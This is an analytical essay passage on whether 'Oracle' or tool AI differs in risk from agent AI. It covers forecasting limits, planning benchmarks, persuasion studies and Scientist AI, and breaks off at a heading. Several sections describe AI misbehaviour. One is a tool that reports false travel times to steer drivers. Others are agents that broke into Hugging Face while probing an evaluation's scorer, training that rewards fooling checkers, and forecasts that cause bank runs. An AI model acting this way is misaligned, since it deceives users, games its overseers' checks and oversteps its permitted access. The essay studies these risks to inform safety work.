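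Chaos sets a harder limit, because small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson give the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days do worse than a guess based on past weather for the same place. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, the time it takes the error to double ten times.

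No amount of intelligence can remove this limit, because every measurement has some error and quantum physics rules out perfect precision. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too, though they acknowledge this is unsettled. They point out that the statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when its details aren't. For example, nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

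One commenter under their post objected that intelligence is mainly useful for getting results, which often doesn't require prediction. A skilled pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it where the flippers can still control it. Similarly, a deviation that doubles every day grows about a millionfold in 20 days, but someone who measures it daily and corrects everything except the measurement error can keep it below twice that error indefinitely.

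An Oracle can't make such corrections itself, although people who act on its forecasts may change the outcomes. Another commenter suggested asking an Oracle for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events. A flood defence, for example, can work without anyone knowing when the next storm will come.

Steering requires enough influence to make corrections, and in a chaotic system the corrections have to continue because the effect of a single push soon becomes unpredictable. Other people may also be steering. A commenter pointed out that if they can respond quickly, they can undo an intervention with much less intelligence than it took to plan, and that they can make themselves hard to predict by making some decisions at random.

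## How a superhuman planner differs from a capable tool

Steering outcomes takes a plan as well as a forecast. A **superhuman planner** makes plans that, across many real-world domains, work better than those trained people could devise under stated conditions. A route finder doesn't qualify, even though it plans a drive across a city faster than anyone with a paper map. People have argued since 2012 about what separates a superhuman planner from a capable tool.

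### The argument over Google Maps

Karnofsky raised the issue in a critique of the Singularity Institute, the research charity where Yudkowsky worked. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces the passage. His tools and agents share one calculation, where *D* is the data, *a* is an action, *P* is the quantity to maximise and E is an expected value:

choose *a* to maximise E[*P* | *D*, *a*]

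Karnofsky argued that nearly all software separates calculating which action to take from executing that action, so a programmer can turn an agent into a tool by leaving out the execution step. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top answers with their scores.

He also answered two objections. Gathering data is itself an action, but a tool can treat *D* as fixed and print a suggestion about what else to collect. If people use a tool to improve its own design, they can stop after a set number of rounds and have a better tool.

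This shows that a system can plan well without acting on its plans. It's still unclear whether people can rely on the printout, because Karnofsky didn't specify how the system would estimate *P* or summarise a complicated plan.

Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps searches a network of roads that people have already measured, while a system that accepted any goal would have to build its own model of the world, work out what the user wanted, search through actions that nobody had listed, and explain the result. He argued that it would need to do original computer science and write its own programs to beat humanity's best solutions, since that is how people found 20-move solutions to the Rubik's Cube.

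Yudkowsky's argument doesn't hold for a single domain that designers have prepared in advance. DeepCubeA outperforms the best human cube solvers in the fewest-moves event without inventing any computer science, because its designers had already done that work. The argument is much more plausible for a planner that must handle any goal it is given, since nobody can prepare every domain beforehand.

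Critics pointed out that Google Maps is useful and does no research. One of them doubted that its routes were beyond trained people who had the same data in a readable form. With enough time, people could match it. Someone following the A* method by hand, at ten seconds a junction, could work through 100,000 junctions in about seven weeks of full-time work. That is too slow for a driver, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes Google Maps as answering routing questions better than any human could. The critics were right that a useful planner can be simple, but they didn't show that a planner for arbitrary goals could be.

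In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagines asking a tool to prevent human suffering. If it offered a plan to kill everyone and a plan to cure all diseases, people would choose the cure. But a real plan would consist of algorithms to run, laboratories to fund and emails to send, and people would have to rely on the tool's summary of what the plan would do. They couldn't train the tool by rating its summaries, because they wouldn't know what the summaries were describing. They could practise on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong considers better than nothing but weak.

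He also made a stronger claim, that a tool would propose only plans that people couldn't stop. Suppose a plan began by telling people to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People would soon refuse to continue and the plan would fail, so the tool would give it a low score. The high-scoring plans would be those that people never wanted to abandon, or couldn't.

This follows only if the tool's score takes people's reactions into account. A tool could instead estimate what would happen if somebody carried out every step. It might then give the murderous plan a high score, but people would read the plan and reject it. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that Karnofsky's formula is ambiguous, because a prediction about an action could mean what happens if people implement it or what happens if the program prints it.

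### Three tests

These arguments suggest three things to find out about any planning system.

One difference is the range of means the system searches. A chess engine considers only legal moves. A system that can write programs, send messages and spend money may find a way to its goal that its designers never thought of, and they can't list the possibilities in advance.

**Does the system's model of the world include its users and itself?** A chess engine predicts the opponent's moves but does not model the person at the keyboard. A planner that represents itself may calculate that a plan will go better with its continued help. Armstrong expected such a system to favour plans that kept people coming back for more advice.

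**Does it choose an output for its accuracy, or for what happens once somebody reads it?** Let *r* be a report, *w* the facts it describes, and *A*(*r*, *w*) a measure of how well the two match. Let *V* be the value of whatever happens afterwards. The two objectives are:

- accuracy: choose *r* to maximise E[*A*(*r*, *w*) | *D*]
- effect: choose *r* to maximise E[*V* | *D*, someone reads *r*]

Suppose a driver can take a main road in 20 minutes or a side road in 24, but one more car on the main road delays other drivers by six minutes in total. An app with the accuracy objective reports 20 and 24 minutes, so the driver takes the main road, and the driver's time plus the delay to others is 26 minutes. Now suppose the app has the effect objective, and *V* is the total time saved. If it falsely reports 30 minutes for the main road, the driver takes the side road and the total falls to 24. The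 false report therefore scores higher, even though the programmer only wanted to reduce congestion.

If the extra car had delayed nobody, both objectives could have produced the same truthful report. To tell which one the system had, an assessor would have to look at how it scores its options or how its developers trained it, as with the fatal prognosis in Yudkowsky's example.

### From route finders to AI agents

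| System | Means it searches | Users and itself in its model | What it chooses an output for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route finder | roads on a map | usually neither | the quickest route |
| Chess engine | legal moves | neither, only an opponent's moves | the result if someone plays the move |
| AlphaFold | shapes of a protein | neither | a match with the real structure |
| Cicero | moves and messages in one game | the other players, and itself as a player | partly the effect of its messages |
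| Current AI agent | whatever code, files and the web allow | often both, to some degree | success at the task, as its trainers measured it |

When thousands of drivers follow the same route-finding app, its advice changes the traffic it predicts. Branwen mentions complaints, especially in Los Angeles, that such apps make congestion worse by giving each driver the route that is best for that driver alone. A company could fix this by modelling how drivers respond to directions and choosing directions that reduce total delay. The app's model would then include its users, and the app would choose outputs for their effect, but it would still search only roads.

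Cicero, which Meta's researchers described in *Science* in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. It predicted what the other players would do, chose a plan, and wrote messages to fit. In high-stakes positions, it also estimated how sending each message would change its prospects and discarded those that would hurt them. In an online league, it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero was not superhuman, but it chose some of its words for their effect on people, which superhuman chess engines don't do.

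Current agents search far more widely. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This shows that they searched widely for ways to reach their goal and had some representation of the process judging them. It doesn't show that they plan better than people, since human hackers break into companies too.

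An agent's purpose in choosing its outputs is harder to identify. Developers often train agents by rewarding results that a checker accepts, which can reinforce both correct work and work that merely fools the checker.

### Why a superhuman tool may be a poor planner

Giving a chess engine a thousand times more computing power makes it play better chess. It will still never suggest postponing the match when the opponent has flu, because it searches only moves on the board.

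Real plans also draw on many domains, and a weakness in one can ruin the plan. Suppose a plan to develop a drug has ten steps, all of which must succeed. If each step has a 99% chance, the plan works about 90% of the time. If one of the ten has only a 50% chance, the plan's chance drops to 46%. AlphaFold can help with the protein's structure, but someone still has to pick the disease, make the compound, recruit patients and persuade a regulator. Perfect structure predictions wouldn't help much if the trial enrolled the wrong patients.

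The training that makes narrow systems superhuman may not work for planners either. AlphaZero learned chess from games whose results were determined by the rules. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to similar training, in which a program can check the answers. Such training is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

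A superhuman planner needn't be superhuman at every step. A system with merely expert knowledge of chemistry, law and logistics might combine them better than any one person, though a fair comparison would then be with a team of experts.

### Measuring tasks by how long people take

The most direct comparison would be to give a system and a group of trained people the same goal, budget and deadline, then carry out both sets of plans. This is expensive, and some plans would take years. Instead, researchers usually measure whether AI agents can complete long tasks, assuming that longer tasks need more planning.

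A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, based mostly on software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR has people do the tasks to find out how long they take, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

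P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the formula gives one half.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those figures imply that *b* is about 0.6, so the model should complete about 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Someone who needs reliable work will care much more about the 80% horizon than the 50% horizon.

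The human times are the weakest part of measuring a model's time horizon. METR (2026) reported in January that 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. A model can therefore seem to have a long time horizon partly because someone overestimated how long a task takes people.

Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed only a few people, largely from its own circles. A programmer who already knows a piece of software may fix it in an hour while an equally skilled newcomer takes a day, so the choice of people can change the time scale.

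The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

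### Sixteen hours

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, and few of those remained for the best models.

The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for that model's time horizon as five to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. METR (2026) said in March that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had cut recent time-horizon estimates by up to 20%.

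METR has since added harder tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

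Designing a useful test is closer to planning than fixing a bug is, since nobody says in advance what a good result looks like. METR's staff may have been demanding judges, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many tests designed by outside researchers they would have found useful. Even so, a superhuman planner would probably have produced something they found useful.

### Why a long horizon shows parity

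A 50% horizon of 16 hours means that a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two working days. People can do these tasks, or METR thinks they can. Completing every one would show that a model can match people on that suite, but, as with a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad, it would not show whether the model can do better.

The horizon also leaves out how often people succeed. A model that finishes a task in half of its attempts is worse than skilled programmers if 80% of them would finish it within 16 hours, but better if only 30% would. To compare the model with people, an assessor would have to report both success rates under the same time limit.

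Even success at much longer tasks wouldn't show that a system could devise a plan beyond the reach of trained people. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled about every four months. At that rate, going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take seven doublings, or 28 months. The resulting system could do a year of one person's work half the time, which would be an enormous change for employers.

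A test with no maximum score can show more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve more improvement than an AI agent for the same money. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets.

METR compared AI models with people on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to estimate that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

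People did better than these models on large budgets, although the estimate of human costs is very uncertain. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the AI ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original. A superhuman planner could stand out in this contest, unlike in a pass-or-fail task, by finding improvements that people couldn't find with the same money, at least in one narrow field.

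### Research tasks at OpenAI

Most tasks in METR's suite are tidier than real work. According to a list Witkin quotes from METR's paper, a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. A general planning a campaign or a company launching a product faces all the difficulties that these tasks mostly leave out. METR wrote in a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks, so it treats benchmark results as rough upper bounds.

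In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had needed human intervention on over half of the four-to-eight-hour internal research tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Those successes came from a person and an agent working together, so they aren't evidence of what the agent could have planned alone.

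A later update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finish without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Even in October, agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. This suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on this work, compared with the "at least 16 hours" that METR had measured in May. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice.

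The two figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI estimated both the human times and the success rates, and an agent may fail an internal task because nobody told it something every employee knows. That matters to an employer, but a newly hired expert would have the same trouble. The success rates also at least roughly doubled in seven months, so a gap measured in October may soon be out of date.

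### Whether tools turn into agents

Branwen gives two reasons to expect that people will build agents with a wide range of means, even if tools would be enough.

Human checking limits how much better software can speed up a process. If checking takes half the time, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace, and if it takes a tenth, the limit is tenfold. The better the software gets, the more output is lost while it waits for the person. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people who weren't grandmasters won by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

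Agents should also be better than tools at finding answers. An agent can always choose not to act, so the best possible agent does at least as well as the best possible tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Often it does better, because it can decide what to look at next. For example, a medical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need.

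The evidence so far supports the economic argument well. OpenAI says that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. The argument about intelligence is sound within its limits, but it compares the best possible systems by their score on the task. Someone who also wants to understand each step before it happens may reasonably prefer a tool with a lower score.

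Karnofsky had anticipated some of this. He thought that if people were going to build agents in a race for power, the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe ones. He also suggested that a tool could gradually skip human checks on its data collection as each proved unnecessary. That is a sensible way to run a tool, but it is also one way a tool could become an agent.

K. Eric Drexler doubts that AI development has to end in a single all-purpose planner. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects that studies of superintelligence have usually assumed a mind inside a rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He instead proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* summarises his question as whether future AI might look a lot like current AI, only better,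 and uses the example of Google Translate, which would still only translate even if it did so better than any human could.

A service can be narrow and still act without asking permission, as a spam filter does when it moves a message to the spam folder. So Branwen could be right that people will stop approving each action, and Drexler could also be right that most systems will keep to a limited job. They disagree about what happens when the job is large. A company that wants a new drug could use separate services for chemistry, trials and regulation, and have people decide how the parts fit together. Or it could give the whole project to one agent, which would be quicker and might find connections that the separate services would miss.

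For now, the evidence favours dividing the work between agents and people, at least at OpenAI. Its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. It therefore makes sense to give agents the monitoring and keep people in charge of the rest. If the lower success rates catch up, there will be less reason to divide the work this way, and the people who coordinate the parts will be the slowest step.

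## What the comparison shows about the risk from Oracles

People who divide work with an AI agent can look over its share before relying on it. An Oracle takes this division as far as it can go, since it leaves every action to people. If a careful comparison finds that its answers are no better than trained people's, it is tempting to conclude that it is no more dangerous than a human adviser. The argument goes:

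1. The Oracle's outputs lie within the human range.
2. People can check anything that trained people could have produced.
3. Society already lives with the harm that such outputs can do.
4. So the Oracle adds little risk.

This argument works for some systems, such as a chatbot that only suggests substitutes for buttermilk, which satisfies all three premises. For a general Oracle, a comparison with people gives limited support to the first premise and none to the other two.

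### What a test can miss

Suppose assessors ask an Oracle 1,000 questions and find that trained people could have produced every answer. By the formula used earlier for small comparison groups, up to 0.3% of its answers to similar questions, or 3,000 in every million, could still be beyond what trained people could produce. The test provides no evidence about other kinds of question.

The result also depends on how hard the assessors try. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems at first, and five once Epoch AI allowed larger budgets and repeated tries. An assessor who stopped at the first figure would have underestimated what the model could do for a determined user.

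A system may also behave differently once people start using it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that leads to the intended behaviour during training and safety tests but not afterwards. For example, a system that has learned to give answers graders approve of will look honest as long as the graders can spot mistakes, but its behaviour may change on questions where they can't.

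### Checks that nobody pays for

The second premise is mistaken because people don't check everything they can check. Suppose an Oracle's tax advice is wrong once in 1,000 answers, a mistake costs the user £5,000, and an accountant charges £50 to check an answer. The expected loss from an unchecked answer is £5, so a sensible user won't pay for the check. If a million users each act on one unchecked answer, about 1,000 mistakes will cost them £5 million in total, even though an accountant could have caught every one.

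That may be an acceptable price, since checking everything would have cost £50 million. But the calculation assumes that mistakes occur at random. If somebody has tampered with the system, or its training has favoured errors that graders miss, the mistakes may be concentrated where checks are rare and losses are large, which would make the £5 estimate far too low.

Steve Byrnes's old post *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, which he has said no longer reflects his thinking, proposed a simple rule to keep humans in charge: advanced AI systems should be allowed to do nothing except display pixels on a screen. Outside auditors would have some chance of verifying that a system followed this rule, whereas it is hard to define how much an agent may safely do. A commenter objected that people who technically remain in the loop may make little difference in practice, and that businesses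 sometimes gain by removing them. In high-frequency trading, for instance, waiting for a person would lose the trade.

The rule would still help, because it would stop a system from acting in the seconds before anyone noticed a problem. But it can't make people read the screen carefully.

### Beyond people, but harmless

Chess provides many examples of harmless outputs beyond human range. They are counterexamples to the opposite argument, suggested by Yudkowsky's worry about answers that people take on faith, that such outputs are dangerous. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) mentions a database of perfect play for every ending with six pieces or fewer, in which the best moves can look weird even to experts. It also describes AlphaZero's 100-game match against Stockfish, then the strongest chess program and already far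 better than any person. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72. Human players then studied its games and seem to have pushed the pawns at the edge of the board more often as a result.

These moves are harmless partly because they can affect only a game of chess. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is reassuring because the automatic checks give mathematicians more reason to trust it than they have to trust many human proofs.

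Whether an output is within human range and whether people can check it are therefore separate questions:

| | People can check it at a price they will pay | People can't check it, or won't |
|---|---|---|
| **Within human range** | a 22-move solution to a Rubik's Cube | a summary of a lease, for a tenant who can't afford a lawyer |
| **Beyond human range** | the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis | an energy plan better than any expert's, with results that take decades to appear |

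The tenant has more reason to worry about a mistake than the mathematicians do, even though any competent lawyer could have written the tenant's summary. Better checking tools can also move an output from the right-hand column to the left without making it any easier for a human to produce, as Lean did for long proofs.

A correct answer can still be dangerous, depending on who receives it. Anyone can check the prime factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them together, but a quick method of finding such factors would let whoever had it break widely used encryption. A working recipe for a nerve agent is also dangerous, even though trained humans could produce one and a chemist could check it.

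### Persuasion

The third premise, that society already copes with harm of this kind, depends on the amount of harm staying about the same. People put up with propagandists and swindlers partly because skilled ones are scarce and can talk to only a few people at a time. An Oracle can affect the world only through its readers, so the risk it poses depends heavily on how well it can persuade them.

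*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems were leading models from several companies, instructed to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

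The human side included very good persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The most persuasive person in each group won £1,000.

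| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters received coaching in two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old chats. Their scores rose by about one point, which could easily be chance. Chess and Go players who studied AI play improved more convincingly, perhaps because they could copy the AI's good moves, while the debaters couldn't copy its typing speed.

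The AI's lead over the coached debaters depended heavily on speed. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write one, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, its lead disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). A test that equalised speed would therefore have placed the AI within human range, even though its readers would still have faced the faster version.

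The extra words contained more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation for the unrestricted AI compared with 12 when it was slowed down. Across the groups of people and AI systems, those that made more claims were generally more persuasive. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number. Checking all 37 claims from a 14-minute chat would take over an hour at two minutes each.

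Few readers seem to have noticed the errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the reader's sense that the other party had lied or made things up. The AI was somewhat less persuasive to readers who already knew more about the issue, but it still influenced them.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

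A campaign would need about 167,000 hours of canvassers' time to hold a million such conversations at ten minutes each, which would cost about £23 million at the £140 an hour these canvassers earned. An AI system can hold many conversations at once, so it could have a much larger total effect even if it were no more persuasive than a canvasser.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. It is also unclear how well the results extend beyond the experiment. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and the most they could give away was £1. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. A doctor talking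 to a longstanding patient might do much better than these canvassers.

The researchers told the models to persuade, so the experiments show what a system can do when given that aim, but not that an Oracle trained for accuracy would try to persuade. Still, the results make it hard to rely on readers as the safeguard if an Oracle's training or instructions go wrong.

### Good and bad advice about chess

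Chess offers a safe way to study dishonest advice, because programs already play far better than the people they would advise. Miller and colleagues propose randomly giving a player either a friendly adviser, which tries to make the player win, or a hostile one, which tries to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of getting each kind but not which one they have.

Suppose a player wins 50% of games alone, 90% when obeying a friendly adviser and 10% when obeying a hostile one. If 40% of advisers are friendly, a player who always obeys wins 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42% of games, and would do better to ignore them. The player can gain from the advisers only by working out which suggestions to follow. Miller and colleagues want to find the share of friendly advisers below which players do better by ignoring all advice. A threshold of 20% would be more encouraging for the use of Oracles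 than one of 40%, because advice would remain useful even with fewer friendly advisers.

The experimenters would train the advisers much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, at first with another program as the player receiving the advice. To check whether the player is using the advice, they could ask it for a move before the advice arrives, then let it change only to a move an adviser suggests. People could replace the program once the advisers were good enough.

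Both kinds of adviser would need to understand people, not just chess. A hostile adviser would have to find moves that look good now but lose later, since an obvious blunder would expose it. A friendly one might have to recommend a move whose merits the player can see instead of the strongest move. That would limit how much people could benefit from even an honest superhuman adviser.

Zane (2023), a LessWrong user, tried a similar experiment with human advisers and described the first game in *Deception Chess*. A player called Alex played against a chess program while taking advice from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. The advisers could argue with one another, and the game took about two and a half hours.

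Alex won, but he misjudged the advisers. He put 70% on the honest one being Aphyer, who was a liar. Aphyer had planned to build trust with good advice and betray Alex later, but the program collapsed before he could. He also tried to talk Alex out of a move by inventing a danger to Alex's queen. A chess engine later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake.

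Alex focused more on judging the moves than on who proposed them. He found it much easier to tell whether a suggested move was good than to think of one himself, and he avoided anything that looked risky. This protected him even though he trusted the wrong person. It also made him turn down some strong moves that looked suspicious but came from the honest adviser.

The second game went worse. The player was new to chess, the advisers could explain little beyond general strategy, and the honest adviser had trouble making his case. Near the end he insisted that a capture would be a terrible blunder, but time was short, and the player captured anyway and lost. The player was also confused about how to write moves down and hadn't realised that there were two liars.

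The two games Zane organised show that a liar of ordinary human ability can earn a player's trust by telling the truth most of the time. An Oracle's record of good answers is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, particularly if the earlier questions mattered less than the next one. Two games are too few to show how often people would spot bad advice.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

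An Oracle can also do harm without intent to deceive. Publishing a forecast may change what happens if people act on it, so a system rewarded for accuracy may gain by making events more predictable.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers who see a high probability are more likely to withdraw their own. If the published forecast is *p*, the chance of a bank run becomes

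*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

A forecast is self-fulfilling, or a **fixed point**, if *f*(*p*) = *p*, so that it is still correct after people have read it. Here there are three such forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. We can work out the expected Brier score for each, and for two others:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
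|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A system gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast slightly overstates the danger, but it makes a run very likely, and likely events are easy to forecast. A system that maximised its score would therefore help ruin a bank that had a 90% chance of avoiding a run under the most favourable honest forecast.

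The Brier score is a **proper scoring rule**, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule, under which any other report scores worse, can fail to reward honesty when forecasts do affect outcomes. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, unless it is an extreme such as 0% or 100%. In their simulations with a rule equivalent to the Brier score, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common.

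Choosing a suitable scoring rule is a partial remedy. The error can't exceed the strength of the forecast's influence multiplied by a ratio that depends on the scoring rule. For a question with two possible outcomes, a designer can choose a rule that makes this ratio as small as desired, provided the influence is bounded. No rule can do this for three or more outcomes, so the remedy would work for forecasting whether a candidate wins but not which of three candidates wins.

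Another approach is to keep adjusting the forecast to match what happened after the previous one, without rewarding the system for changing the outcome. In the bank example, the forecast settles at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. Both forecasts are accurate, but a bank run is likely with the 90% forecast. Someone would still have to notice that there was a choice and prefer the 10% forecast.

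Miller and colleagues mention a third idea, from Armstrong and O'Rorke: reward an Oracle only for answers that nobody sees. The system then can't improve its score by influencing readers. But its forecast describes a world in which nobody read it, so it may be wrong once published. This isn't a problem when forecasting tomorrow's weather, but it could be a serious one when forecasting a bank run, because depositors may react to the forecast.

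### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues want to build a powerful predictor that has no aims for the world. They call it Scientist AI because it is meant to explain what it observes and leave action to others. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported in June 2025 that Bengio had launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

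The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data, and the other answers questions by combining the theories' predictions, with more weight for the more probable theories. If *T* is a theory and *D* is the data, the probability of an answer is

P(answer | *D*) = Σ P(answer | *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

where the sum covers all the theories. Suppose one theory of a new drug has a 70% probability and implies a 1% risk of serious harm, while a rival with a 30% probability implies a 20% risk. The combined risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report 1% and might approve a drug that a more cautious system would stop.

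Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to help scientists, assist with research on safer AI, and act as a guardrail for AI agents. The guardrail would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance was too high. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, the system could make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or can't affect anything.

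They also argue that more computing power should make the system safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution to its training objective, which is the correct probabilities given its data. They contrast this with current AI systems, citing experiments in which deceptive behaviour became more common with more training.

In July 2026 LawZero published a more formal argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two parts of the method. The first is to label the training text so that the system can distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true". The system could then learn from human writing without adopting the writers' biases and aims. The second is **consequence invariance**, which means that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers on the world. In the bank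 example, the system would not be rewarded for a run that its own forecast had caused.

LawZero argues that serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, and that this training doesn't push the system towards it. Under the paper's conditions, the chance of producing a dangerous predictor is therefore very small. This is a mathematical argument, so its relevance to a real system depends on how closely that system meets them. The paper also says that its guarantees don't prevent someone from using the predictor as part of an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger arrangement that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

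In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI systems. He doesn't present the project as a reason to continue.

### When the answer is a plan

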